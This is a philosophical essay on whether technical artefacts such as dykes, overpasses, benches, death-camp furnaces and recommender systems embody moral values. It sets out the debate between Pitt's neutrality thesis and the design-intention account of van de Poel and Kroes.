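# Whether technology embodies values, and why those values are hard to know

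## What it means for a technology to embody a value

Artefacts are material things that people make to perform some function. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether artefacts can be morally good or bad in themselves, or whether only people, their acts and the outcomes can be. Philosophers say that an artefact embodies a value when the value belongs to the artefact itself, and not only to the people who make or use it. The dispute matters to designers because value sensitive design, a method used mostly in information technology, aims to build moral values into products from the start, and that aim is mistaken if products cannot hold values.

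A sea dyke is a useful example. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch Delta Commission advised on how strong the country's sea defences should be. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission calculated that the water at Hoek van Holland, which reached 3.85 metres above the standard sea level that night, could have reached 5 metres if everything had gone wrong at once. Based on flood records, the chance of such a level was about 1 in 10,000 in any year. The commission also compared the cost of stronger defences with the losses from a flood, including loss of life, but that calculation was very uncertain. The commission settled on 1 in 10,000 as the safety standard.

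A dyke built to this standard clearly serves safety. Philosophers dispute whether the safety belongs in any sense to the dyke, which would make the dyke itself good, or only to the people who live behind it and find it useful.

### Influencing values and embodying them

The statement that technology is "full of values" can mean two things, only one of which is controversial. Nearly everyone accepts the other, that technology influences what people do and care about. Verbeek (2014), in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, gives the example of ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan shows, among other things, the fold in the nape of the fetus's neck, which is a sign of its health. Parents who see that image come to see their unborn child as a possible patient and, where abortion is available, a congenital disease as suffering they could prevent. The scan doesn't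 force anyone to end a pregnancy, but it affects even parents who refuse it, because refusing is now a moral decision. Verbeek mentions children who sued their parents or doctors for having let them be born.

The controversial claim is that an artefact is itself good or bad, however people use it. The ultrasound case does not establish this, because someone could accept every detail of it and still say that only the parents' decision and its consequences are good or bad. A hard winter also changes what people decide and care about, and no one concludes that winter embodies a moral value.

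Beyond claiming that technologies influence people, Verbeek describes them as "morally charged" and treats moral agency as something that people and things produce together, though he denies that a thing can be a moral agent on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* cautions that such descriptions can conflate three separate ideas: that technologies are value-laden, that they shape human action, and that they meet the criteria for moral agency. For example, a person can believe that a dyke embodies safety without believing that it acts or that it could be morally responsible for a flood.

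### Value and reasons

To ask whether a dyke is valuable, we need an idea of value that does not already assume the answer. In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) link value to reasons. If a thing is valuable in some respect, people have reasons of some kind to respond to it favourably. The fitting response may be to want it, admire it, care for it, enjoy it or promote it, depending on the value and the situation. People have reason to admire a beautiful painting, for example. If a thing is bad, they have reason to disapprove of it or oppose it.

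Philosophers have long disagreed about whether value or reasons come first. Consequentialists start from value, and hold that people have reason to do whatever produces more of it. Thomas Scanlon starts from reasons, and holds that to call a thing good is to say that it has other properties that provide reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces a related view, that a thing is good because it is fitting to value it, to Franz Brentano and several British philosophers of the early twentieth century. It also records Brand Blanshard's objection that this gets the explanation backwards, since it is fitting to value a thing because the thing is good. Van de Poel and Kroes take no side, and do not need to, since all parties can accept that where there is value there are reasons.

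A person can have a reason to protect an object even if the object has no value. Suppose that a woman has promised to give a friend an umbrella tomorrow. She now has a reason to guard the umbrella against theft, but the reason comes from her promise, and she would have it even if the umbrella were worthless. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. A contractor whom the government pays to maintain a dyke likewise has a reason to look after it because of the payment, whether or not the dyke is valuable. Much of the argument over embodied values is about whether people's reasons for welcoming or abhorring an artefact come from the artefact itself or from the people who designed it and the people who use it.

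Linking value to reasons also distinguishes what is valuable from what people happen to value. People sometimes prize worthless things and neglect good ones, so a survey of the residents behind the dyke would not answer the question either.

### Four kinds of value

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers used "intrinsic value" to mean both value that doesn't depend on a thing's circumstances and value that a thing has for its own sake. G. E. Moore, who did most to fix the term's meaning, held that a value is intrinsic to a thing only if the thing would have it in every circumstance and always to the same degree. To find such values, he proposed imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether it would still be good. He assumed that only things valuable for their own sake could pass this test.

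*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) draws two distinctions about value. The first concerns where a thing's value comes from. Value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own properties, and extrinsic if it depends on the thing's relations to something else, such as its history or its users. The second is "between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods" (Korsgaard, quoted in Langton, 2007). A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental" as people often assume. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations.

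| | Intrinsic (depends only on the thing itself) | Extrinsic (depends on its relations) |
|---|---|---|
| **Final** (valuable for its own sake) | Pleasure, as hedonists see it | A mother's wedding ring |
| **Instrumental** (valuable as a means) | A stone hard enough to crack nuts | A hammer that suits its user's strength |

The stone is the least certain of these examples, because its usefulness arguably depends on there being nuts to crack and someone who wants to eat them. Van de Poel and Kroes leave open whether all four combinations make sense.

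The wedding ring is the most relevant example for technology. A daughter may keep her mother's ring for no further purpose, without ever wearing it or thinking of selling it. A jeweller's copy, identical down to the scratches, would not replace it, because her mother never wore the copy. The ring's value is final, because the daughter values it for its own sake, and extrinsic, because she does so on account of its relation to her mother. Moore's usage excluded this combination.

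Some philosophers doubt that this combination exists. They would say that the valuable thing is a state of affairs, such as the family still having the ring the mother wore, and that the ring is only part of it. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) defend the separation of final from intrinsic value, and in a later version of the paper they argue that such states, if they are valuable at all, owe their value to the things involved. They suspect that people want to reduce all value to the value of states because they mistakenly believe that the only proper responses to value are preferring and promoting. Those responses are directed at states of affairs, whereas cherishing can be directed at an object such as the ring.

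If only states of affairs could be valuable, no object could be, and the neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts cannot embody values, would be true whatever particular artefacts were like. Van de Poel and Kroes acknowledge this in a footnote and simply assume that objects can have value. For a reader who rejects that assumption, examples such as dykes cannot count against the neutrality thesis.

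### What an artefact is

A natural dune may keep out the sea as well as a dyke does, but people made the dyke for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "technical artefact" to mean an object with an author and a purpose. This excludes waste and by-products, which people produce but not for a purpose.

Kroes and his colleague Anthonie Meijers call this the dual nature of technical artefacts. A dyke is a physical thing, and an engineer can describe its height, slope and weight without mentioning what anyone wants. It also has a function, which nobody can describe without mentioning what people want from the dyke. An artefact needs both a physical structure and an intended function. A heap of clay that nobody intends for anything is not a dyke, and the many attempts to build a perpetual motion machine have failed because no structure can carry out that intention.

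An artefact's function also gives people a standard for judging it. Van de Poel and Kroes (2006), in *Technology and Normativity*, point out that people base claims about proper use and malfunction on the functions they attribute to artefacts. We call a dyke defective if it lets water through, but not a dune. On a widely held view, "defective" here can only mean that the dyke does not behave as somebody intended. Not everyone accepts that functions depend on intentions in this way. Biologists speak of the function of the heart although nobody designed it, and philosophers have not agreed on an account of function that covers both hearts and dykes.

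In their 2014 chapter, van de Poel and Kroes assume that the designer's intentions, not the user's, make an object the kind of artefact it is. Their account of where values come from depends on this assumption, but the dual nature of artefacts does not, because a user's purposes are just as external to an object's material as a designer's.

Two other philosophers, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, describe the human side of an artefact through its use plan, the series of actions by which people are supposed to use it to reach a goal. The use plan of a stepladder is roughly to unfold it, lock the hinges, stand it on level ground and climb it. On their view, anyone who designs an artefact also designs a use plan for it, and without such a plan there is only a physical object. This gives "proper use" a fairly definite meaning, namely use that follows the plan. Propping a door open with a stepladder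 is therefore not proper use, even if it works.

### Which kind of value is in dispute

Van de Poel and Kroes use these distinctions to ask what a defender of neutrality denies. The defender cannot be denying that artefacts have instrumental value, because calling them mere tools implies that they are useful.

They also make a more ambitious argument, that instrumental value may not be value at all. A sharp knife gives a person reason to use it only if she has reason to cut something, and merely wanting to cut, they argue, does not give her one. Rationality requires her to choose suitable means to her ends, but that requirement does not come from the knife. So the knife's usefulness fails the test that links value to reasons. This argument relies on the contested view that wanting something never by itself gives a person a reason to pursue it. Their conclusion about neutrality does not depend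 on this argument, since both sides agree that artefacts are useful.

Intrinsic final value is no better a candidate. The dyke would have to keep this value whatever its relations to anything else, including the people who built it and the people it protects. But the dyke's function is one of those relations. Without them, any value left would belong to the dyke as a mass of clay, and a natural bank of the same shape and material would have it too. It is therefore close to true by definition that artefacts lack this kind of value, and we learn nothing about technology from it.

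The remaining candidate is extrinsic final value, the kind that the wedding ring has. A car from the 1920s may be valuable for its own sake because few are left, and the guillotine that killed Louis XVI because of whom it killed. A defender of neutrality can accept both examples, because neither value comes from the object's design. The dispute is over the narrower claim that an artefact's designed properties can make it morally valuable for its own sake. For the dyke, the question is whether the fact that it was built to keep people safe gives anyone a reason to value it beyond its usefulness when the water rises.

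### Whether anyone could tell

Even if artefacts embody values, people may not be able to find out which ones. If an artefact's value depends partly on a design intention (what its designer meant it to do or serve), examining the artefact may not reveal that value. Embodied values would then be epistemically opaque, meaning that people could not reliably discover which value an artefact embodies, or whether it embodies any. An artefact could still embody a value that people could not identify. The Dutch dykes are an easy case because a commission recorded its reasoning, but most objects in a kitchen drawer come with no such record.

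In the philosophy of computer simulation, the same phrase describes a computation whose steps are too many or too complicated for any person to follow and check in full, which makes it hard to understand how a result came about. An artefact can be opaque in the sense that concerns values even when its workings are plain, as they are when a dyke holds back water.

### Who disagrees with whom

Joseph Pitt argues that technology is value-neutral because artefacts are dead matter, with nothing in them that could bear a value. Most philosophers of technology reject this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about where the value comes from. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value if it can serve that value because somebody designed it to. Other philosophers trace the value to affordances, the actions that an artefact makes possible for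 its users, or to what the artefact contributes to a larger system of people, rules and machines. Verbeek objects that the question itself separates people and their morality from inert things.

A technology's values are easier to check under some of these answers than others. An engineer can test how much water a dyke will hold back, but its builders' intentions are a matter of history, and sometimes nobody wrote them down.

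## The view that technology is neutral

Many people outside philosophy think that artefacts hold no values. If they are right, there are no values to search for in the archives. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who thinks that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself and that only its use matters. Her example is GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) report that their computing students at Northeastern University often see new technologies as simply tools and think any ethical concerns are for the user, not the designer. They base this on their impression from teaching, not on a survey.

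Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality thesis at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, who does so in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, reject the thesis but call Pitt's defence the most coherent they know. Pitt claims that artefacts cannot embody values, so a single convincing example would refute him. According to Heyndels, even an imaginary one would be enough.

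### Pitt's argument

Pitt starts from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", which he first saw on a bumper sticker in the late 1970s. He thinks it is partly right, because a gun does nothing by itself, but he adds that people rarely kill with their bare hands.

Pitt needs a definition of value to decide whether an artefact can hold one, and he sees a problem with two possible definitions. If only people can have values by definition, then technology is neutral by definition too, and he admits that arguing this way would be cheating. If everything people make carries some trace of their values, then technology does have values, but this is trivial.

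Pitt settles on the definition that a value is "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that moves a person or group to act. Values differ from goals because people are finished with a goal once they reach it, while someone who values honesty goes on valuing it. People can also rank their values differently as circumstances change. Pitt imagines a dying woman who asks her favourite grandchild to marry Sally, a neighbour. The grandchild has already proposed to someone else, but promises anyway so that she dies happy. If she had been in good health, he would have told her the truth. He values honesty either way, but when she is dying he values something else more. Pitt holds that people show what they value by what they do, so someone who names the end of poverty as a goal but does nothing about it has not shown that they value it.

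Pitt then looks for values in an actual artefact, a Long Island overpass. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had overpasses there built low to keep buses, and the poorer New Yorkers who relied on them, away from the beaches. Historians dispute this, but Pitt's argument doesn't depend on the history. He asks the reader to point to the prejudice in the working drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one number as a moral value and the other as ordinary engineering. In the finished bridge, Pitt sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He concludes that if Moses was prejudiced, the prejudice was his, and that people who find it in the bridge are speaking metaphorically.

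Pitt rejects the possible reply that artefacts hold values of a special, technological kind, arguing that nobody knows what such values would look like. They would also not be the human values that critics such as Winner claim to find.

### Whose values a stadium would hold

Pitt's second argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that artefacts can hold values. Some people at Virginia Tech say that the university's football stadium stands for a value, and Pitt asks whose value it is. The president and the alumni may care about the prestige of a winning team. People proud of the university may see the stadium as a symbol of everything good about it, and the players may see it as a route to a well-paid professional career. Pitt says that these are all people's values, and that seeing the stadium as a symbol of a value does not put the value in the stadium.

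The people who make an artefact add many more values. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements in their work. Pitt extends the point to all decisions, since anyone who explains why they chose one option over another will appeal to a value. Suppose a company bids to build a device below a certain weight, size and price. Its designers argue over proposals, its managers decide whether to submit one, the customer asks for changes, and then production and marketing staff make decisions of their own. If values passed from decisions into things, the device would hold so many that nobody could separate them. Calling it value-laden would then mean only that people made decisions in producing it.

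Pitt ends by separating three claims: that artefacts hold no values, that they hold too many for the point to matter, and that nobody knows whether they hold any, because nobody knows what values look like. He says he has mainly defended the second. But that claim does not show that artefacts are neutral, since an artefact with many values still has values. At most it shows that people would struggle to tell which values an artefact holds, and even this varies from case to case. Many people made decisions about the Dutch dykes, for example, but the purpose of the dykes' height is still easy to identify.

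Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, answers the stadium example by comparing it with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is, but it remains one even if somebody disagrees. Similarly, a cross in a church has a religious meaning no matter how one visitor interprets it. The physical object also limits what people can plausibly see in it. Miller says that the university would have built something different if it had not valued football, and that a dozen dingy bleachers could not have stood for prestige. This shows that people can learn from a stadium what its builders valued, but Pitt could accept that and still say that the values belong to the builders.

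### The bomb in the suitcase

The neutrality thesis is hard to believe if it means that technology makes no moral difference. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) defend a weaker version. They define the Strong Neutrality Thesis as the view that artefacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. The Weak Neutrality Thesis, which they defend, keeps the first two claims but accepts that artefacts sometimes affect how people should judge an action.

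Peterson and Spahn imagine a terrorist who means to kill ten million people with a small atomic bomb hidden in a suitcase. In one version, he presses a button and the bomb goes off. In the other, he presses it with the same intention, but nothing happens because the suitcase contains no bomb. They argue that pressing the button is wrong when the bomb is there but need not be wrong when it is not, at least if consequences have some moral importance. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, thinks the terrorist acts immorally either way, though only the explosion would give anyone a claim to reparations. On both readings, the bomb makes a moral difference without having to be an agent.

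The difference that the bomb makes, like that of the hard winter, is no evidence that the bomb itself is bad, but it is also no evidence that the bomb lacks moral value. Peterson and Spahn conclude that artefacts have at most instrumental value, but they support this with a separate argument, in a reply to two philosophers who judge whole sets of possible actions as better or worse. Peterson and Spahn prefer a theory on which only individual actions have moral properties, because it assumes less. They think a wall can no more be morally good than a prime number can. In their introduction to the volume that contains Pitt's chapter, Kroes and Verbeek point out that traditional ethics goes further. If only acts and agents can be judged morally, then calling a gun neutral is as confused as calling it bad.

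A simpler theory is preferable only if the theories are otherwise equally good. Someone who thinks a dyke is good because people built it for safety will say the theories are not otherwise equal, because the simpler one leaves out something true about the dyke.

### Whether a value must be identifiable

Miller restates Pitt's main argument as two premises. The first is that if artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts. The second is that people cannot do this. Pitt concludes that artefacts embody no values, or only trivially.

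Pitt never argues directly that values must be identifiable. Miller traces the idea to Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless it makes some practical difference. Miller objects that a value can be present even if people cannot find it. Low bridges and divided benches are effective partly because few people notice what they do. People also stop noticing familiar technology, as those who wear glasses stop noticing the frames. Miller also imagines a blind woman who admires great archers but cannot recognise a good archer when she meets one, even though the archer's excellence is real.

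Heyndels also rejects neutrality, but thinks these replies miss Pitt's argument. Pitt requires only that people be able to identify a value, whether or not they notice it. The blind woman might recognise a good archer from the way the archer talks or how long each shot takes, and if she could not, someone else could. Likewise, a person who cannot program can't tell from a social network's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a programmer may. To refute Pitt's premise, Miller would need an artefact with a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't offer one.

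Heyndels does not defend the premise either, since Pitt never explains who must be able to identify the value. If values depend on what designers intended, the missing example may be easy to supply, such as an object whose makers left no record of their purpose. Someone who accepts Pitt's premise would conclude that the object embodies no value, while someone who rejects the premise could say that it embodies a value nobody will ever know.

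### Whether Pitt's definition decides the matter

Miller also objects that Pitt's definition of value settles the question in advance. If values are endorsements that move people to act, then bridges cannot have them, and no one needs to inspect a bridge's drawings to find out. Pitt partly admits this, remarking that it makes little sense to speak of artefacts having motivations and that this may not be too bad a result. Costa and Andrade conclude that the definition fails the standard Pitt set when he ruled out winning the argument by stipulation.

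Miller proposes instead that a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, whether or not it motivates anyone. A person can value the beauty of mathematics, for example, without wanting to do any. Heyndels argues that Pitt's definition makes a more basic mistake by confusing what people endorse with their endorsement of it. If a woman endorses loyalty, the value is loyalty, and her endorsement is a fact about her. This seems right, and it removes Pitt's most direct argument that technology is neutral, but it does not show that any artefact embodies a value.

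Alternatively, Pitt may have taken a figure of speech literally. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) says that nobody who rejects neutrality thinks values are physically inside things, and that Pitt is "virtually alone" in reading the neutrality thesis that way. Swoboda and Lauwaert take the thesis to mean that an artefact's design alone gives no reason to expect that using it will bring about what a value favours. To refute this version, a critic must show that the design makes such results likely.

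On that reading, a dyke is not neutral, since an engineer can tell from its height and strength that it will probably save lives. But the test may be too easy to pass. A poisonous mushroom's chemistry also gives good reason to expect harm, but few people would say that the mushroom embodies cruelty. A defender of neutrality could therefore accept that designs make some results likely and still deny that artefacts are good or bad.

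### The divided bench

Pitt's other premise is that people cannot identify values from artefacts. Miller replies that all observation involves interpretation. Without a theory, he says, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be little more than a description of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Identifying a value also takes theory, in this case moral theory, so our inability to see a value on a blueprint gives Pitt's premise little support. Designers also sometimes write their values down. The design documents for a computer game meant to teach girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Miller treats such documents as evidence of the values an artefact embodies, not as the location of those values.

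For artefacts without helpful documents, he offers what he calls the Values-Principle. An artefact may be said to embody the values of a function if three conditions hold:

1. The function is value-laden.
2. Certain physical features of the artefact are required to perform it effectively.
3. The presence of those features in the artefact has "no other reasonable justification".

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an artefact that fails them might still embody a value.

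One of Miller's examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats that stop people from lying down. That function is value-laden because it affects who may rest in a public place, and mostly affects people who have nowhere else to sleep. A bench without bars or something similar would not perform it. But a city council may have another reasonable justification for the bars, since they can help frail people sit down and stand up. If that is a good enough reason for bars of this height and spacing, the principle doesn't apply, and the bench may or may not embody hostility to homeless people. Heyndels mentions benches with spikes, which are a clearer case because spikes don't help people stand up.

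To apply the principle, then, an investigator has to rule out other explanations. Besides examining the bench, the investigator needs to know how people use benches, and perhaps what the council discussed. Miller's example of a case where the facts are missing is the iPhone XS, which some reports claimed automatically smoothed wrinkles in selfies using a dedicated part of its chip. If that hardware had no other use, Miller says, it would embody social and aesthetic values. But Apple does not disclose enough about its hardware and software for outsiders to check.

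Pitt could also object to the first condition. On his view, the bench's function is just what the council wants from it, so calling the function value-laden describes the council. Heyndels makes a similar point about another of Miller's examples, a road sign that warns of danger. Miller says that the sign embodies safety because a warning needs a suitable material form, one that drivers can read. Heyndels argues that Pitt can agree with all of this and still say that painted metal means nothing until people interpret it.

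Heyndels thinks that Pitt goes wrong at an earlier step, by treating artefacts as mere physical objects and overlooking their dual nature as physical objects with functions. Researchers can investigate what a bench or a bridge is for, even though functions have no colour or weight. If this is right, Pitt looked for values in a description of the object that left out what makes it an artefact.

### Who gets the blame

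Pitt suspects that some people deny neutrality to avoid responsibility. He describes a driver who hits a child because the brakes fail. Either the driver neglected to maintain the brakes, or somebody made, installed or inspected them badly. In each case a person is at fault, and blaming the brakes would excuse them. Peterson and Spahn worry that talk of morally relevant artefacts could draw attention away from human responsibility for atrocities, though they call this a practical remark and not an objection to the view's coherence. Miller answers that neutrality gives people an excuse too, since arms companies claim that they merely supply neutral tools.

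It still plays a large part in a recent defence of Pitt. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare Pitt's later essay "Value-Free Technology?" (2023) with an essay against neutrality by the philosopher David Morrow. Morrow argues that people respond to incentives, and that technologies change incentives by making some actions easier and others harder. These changes can have good or bad results, whatever users intend, as when social media platforms encourage compulsive use. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi reply that these facts about behaviour do not prove that technologies have values of their own. They also prefer Pitt's account of responsibility, which covers users, institutions and regulators, to Morrow's emphasis on designers.

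They are right to reply to Morrow that influencing people is not the same as embodying a value. But they take the dispute to be about intrinsic value, which van de Poel and Kroes do not claim artefacts have. And a theory is not true just because it assigns responsibility in a useful way.

### The death-camp furnaces

Critics of neutrality treat the Nazi death camps as the most serious case. Katz (2005), in *On the neutrality of technology*, argues that the camps were not neutral objects that people happened to use for evil. His evidence, as Miller reports it, is largely physical. The furnaces had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster. They had no ornament and did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because no family would be there to bury them. The builders of the gas chambers designed them for efficient killing and secrecy.

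According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons*, the company of that name supplied furnaces and parts of the gas chambers for Auschwitz, and its employees supervised the construction. Facing History & Ourselves, an educational organisation, describes records that Soviet forces found there, including calculations of how many corpses each furnace could burn in a day. Miller's principle fits this case much better than it fits the bench, because the furnaces' unusual features served mass murder and it is hard to think of another reasonable justification for them.

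Miller thinks the case also shows how belief in neutrality affects the people who build things. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a man concerned with technical matters rather than politics. In his memoirs he admitted that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", and said that technology's apparent moral neutrality had left such people without scruples. Ball, in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, similarly complains that the idea of neutrality lets researchers today work on interesting problems without bothering about the ethics. These are reasons to worry about how people use the belief, but they do not show that it is false.

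Miller also argues that whether the thesis is true affects what people may build. In the television series *Torchwood: Miracle Day*, people stop dying, and officials secretly prepare furnaces for those they judge unfit to live. Miller says that if technology is neutral, building such furnaces as a precaution is permissible, and only their use can be wrong. If technology is not neutral, he says, the furnaces are evil in themselves and nobody should build them, even in an emergency.

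A defender of neutrality can answer that engineers should refuse to build the furnaces because they can foresee the murders. Miller finds this too weak. He argues that if the furnaces are neutral, they must have good uses as well as bad ones, and the engineers would have to weigh the good against the bad. This does not follow, because the neutrality thesis is that a furnace has no moral value of its own, which does not require it to have good uses. A person who believes that only acts and people can be evil may still hold that building a furnace for murder is always wrong, since building is an act.

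Both sides can therefore condemn the engineers at Topf and Sons for the same acts. They disagree about whether a furnace is itself evil before anyone has lit it. Katz holds that it is, whereas on Pitt's view only the people who ordered and built it are evil.

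## The view that values come from design intentions

On the intentional account of embodied values, an artifact can be evil even when it is not in use, partly because of what its designers meant it to do. Van de Poel and Kroes, who hold this view, argue that people have reason to abhor the gas chambers of the Nazi camps, and not only the people who designed them, because the chambers were built for mass murder and were capable of it.

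### The definition

On this account, an artefact x embodies a value G if its designed properties "have the potential to achieve or contribute to G (under appropriate circumstances)", and if they have that potential "due to the fact that x has been designed for G". The definition combines three conditions:

1. The designers designed the artefact for the value.
2. Using the artefact is conducive to the value, at least in suitable circumstances.
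3. Using it is conducive to the value because they designed it for that value.

The first condition requires designers to have at least tried to make the artefact capable of serving the value. They may also have tried to make it serve the value as well as possible, or to prevent uses that would damage the value. Van de Poel and Kroes recognise that this could make it seem that designers can put a value into a product just by trying. The second condition prevents that, because attempts can fail.

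The third condition rules out cases where a design achieves its intended value by luck. Suppose a toy company changes its paint because it wrongly believes the old paint is poisonous. To save money, it also removes a small part that children could have swallowed. The company designed the toys for safety, and they are now safer, but only because of the change it made to save money.

Van de Poel and Kroes say in a footnote that their conditions are sufficient, but leave open whether they are also necessary. In later solo work, van de Poel treats them as necessary for an artefact to embody a value. This change greatly affects what the account implies about unintended harms.

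### The dyke, the knife and the pacemaker

A sea dyke meets all three conditions. Engineers design it to protect people from floods, it does protect them, and it does so because of how they designed it. Its function and value are also hard to tell apart, since one could describe its function as providing safety from floods. By contrast, van de Poel and Kroes deny that a hygrometer, which measures humidity, embodies the value of protecting paintings, because that is not what hygrometers are for, even though a museum may use one that way.

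An artefact can also embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to produce chemicals, but if its engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely, and accidents are unlikely as a result, the plant embodies safety.

A bread knife can kill, so it meets the second condition for embodying the disvalue of killing. It fails the first because its makers designed it to cut bread, so it does not embody killing even if somebody commits a murder with it. Likewise, cutting bread helps keep people alive, but an ordinary knife does not embody health, because nobody designed it for health.

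The designers of a badly made pacemaker wanted to save lives, but the device is more likely to kill its users. People may still admire the designers' intentions, but they have no reason to admire the pacemaker.

### Intended, embodied and realised value

These cases show why the account needs three terms. The intended value is the one designers aim for, the embodied value is the one the artefact carries as a result of their work, and the realised value is the one that results when people use it. The designers of the bad pacemaker intended a value that the device does not embody.

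An artefact can also embody a value that its use does not realise. Speed bumps are designed to make traffic safer, but the owner of a racing track might install one to test the drivers' skill at high speed. Van de Poel and Kroes say that this bump still embodies traffic safety, although it does not make the track safer. They adapt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between features that produce a value and features that only help or hinder those that do. The bump's designed properties produce the value, and the racing track hinders them.

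Researchers have since applied the three terms to AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, reports a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realised values of AI systems. For example, designers may make a system explain its outputs so people can judge whether to trust it, but the explanations can also lead them to trust it without good reason.

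Van de Poel later described what designers can do when the realised value differs from the one they intended. If the artefact embodies the intended value, changing how people use it may be enough; otherwise, the designers have to change the artefact as well. They may also need to reconsider their aims when the artefact has unforeseen consequences. For instance, if a system turns out to discriminate, its designers may have to add fairness to the values they design for. Design therefore continues after people start using the artefact, and users can take part in it.

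Since results depend partly on use, they are an imperfect guide to the values an artefact embodies. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest looking at the results of proper use, meaning use that follows the artefact's use plan. They admit that this test can go wrong, because proper use may realise different values in different places, and designers could pass the test by inventing an eccentric use plan that nobody would follow.

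### Reasons of the wrong kind

Van de Poel's main argument against judging an artefact only by its designers' intentions, or only by the effects of its use, is that both approaches rely on reasons of the wrong kind. According to *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, such reasons do not come from the properties that make an object valuable. For example, a promise gave a woman a reason to guard an umbrella even though it was worthless.

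If people judge the bad pacemaker by its designers' aims, their reasons for approving of it come from the designers, not the device. Judging by results can lead to a similar mistake. Van de Poel imagines a self-driving car that causes a fatal accident. The accident does not show that the car is unsafe, because it may have resulted from misuse or exceptional circumstances. In that case, the reasons for objecting come from those causes rather than from the car. Van de Poel concludes that a value belongs to the artefact only if the designers intended it and proper use realises it.

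The argument shows that neither a designer's intentions alone nor a single result is enough to establish which values a technology embodies. It does not show that intentions are necessary, because some results are neither accidents nor misuse. If a car regularly injured people who drove it as the manual instructed, they would have a reason to object to the car itself, whatever its designers had intended.

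Van de Poel also argues that if designers' intentions did not matter, a bread knife would embody killing. People can misuse almost anything, so artefacts would embody far too many values.

### Whether design intentions pass the test

A designer's intentions are not among the dyke's physical properties, so they would be reasons of the wrong kind if only physical properties could provide the right kind. That restriction would also exclude the history of the mother's wedding ring. Anyone who thinks the ring is valuable for its own sake must therefore allow that some facts about an object's past can count.

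On Van de Poel and Kroes's view, designers' intentions are part of what makes an artefact the kind of thing it is. For example, they are part of what makes a bank of clay a dyke. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore include these intentions among the properties that can produce an artefact's value. They exclude whatever depends on a particular context of use, such as a promise to give somebody an umbrella, because the promise is not part of what makes the object an umbrella.

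This explanation suits the dyke, whose function is to keep people safe, better than it suits the chemical plant. The plant is a chemical plant because its engineers meant it to produce chemicals. Their intention to make it safe doesn't make it one, since a plant that was safe by luck would still be a chemical plant. Van de Poel and Kroes avoid this difficulty by counting all the properties that designers put into an artefact, not just those it needs to be an artefact, because they want to know whether designers can put values into things. But this does not show that the engineers' concern for safety belongs to the plant rather than to the engineers.

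They also argue that if the gas chambers had been unable to kill, people would have had reason to condemn the designers but not the chambers. This comparison changes what the artefact can do while keeping the intention the same, so it shows only that the capacity matters. To show that the intention also matters, they would need to compare two things with the same capacity but different histories, such as a dyke and a natural dune that keeps out the sea equally well. People living behind them have reason to look after both. If they have a further reason to value the dyke, it may just be gratitude to its builders, which is the wrong kind of reason.

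Van de Poel and Kroes's speed bump example comes closer to supporting their view. They say that someone who races over a speed bump for the thrill is not responding to it properly, because it is there to make traffic safer. Drivers already have reason to go slowly on a residential street, but van de Poel and Kroes think the bump gives them another. A defender of neutrality could reply that this reason comes from the council that installed the bump, just as a "slow down" sign gives drivers a reason only because somebody is asking them to slow down.

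Design intentions pass the test if what makes an object a dyke can also make it good. Van de Poel and Kroes make this plausible for artefacts whose function is to serve a moral value, but their examples leave room for a defender of neutrality to disagree.

### The recommender system

The hardest case for the account is an artefact that regularly does harm nobody intended. Van de Poel considers a recommender system, which is software that selects which articles, videos or products to show each user. Its designers meant it to serve its customers, but it regularly helps to create echo chambers, where people mostly encounter views they already hold. He associates this effect with the disvalues of untruth and lack of respect. The designers intended neither, so on his account the system embodies neither, and he admits that this conclusion may look wrong.

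He replies that once a harm occurs regularly, designers are obliged to redesign the system for the opposite, positive value, even if they did not intend the harm. Until they do, he says, the system fails to embody a good value, which is different from embodying a bad one.

This reply is not fully satisfying. A bread knife also fails to embody truth, but people object to the recommender because it makes things worse. Van de Poel can say that the recommender's designers have an obligation that knife makers lack, but this describes what the designers should do without explaining what is wrong with the system.

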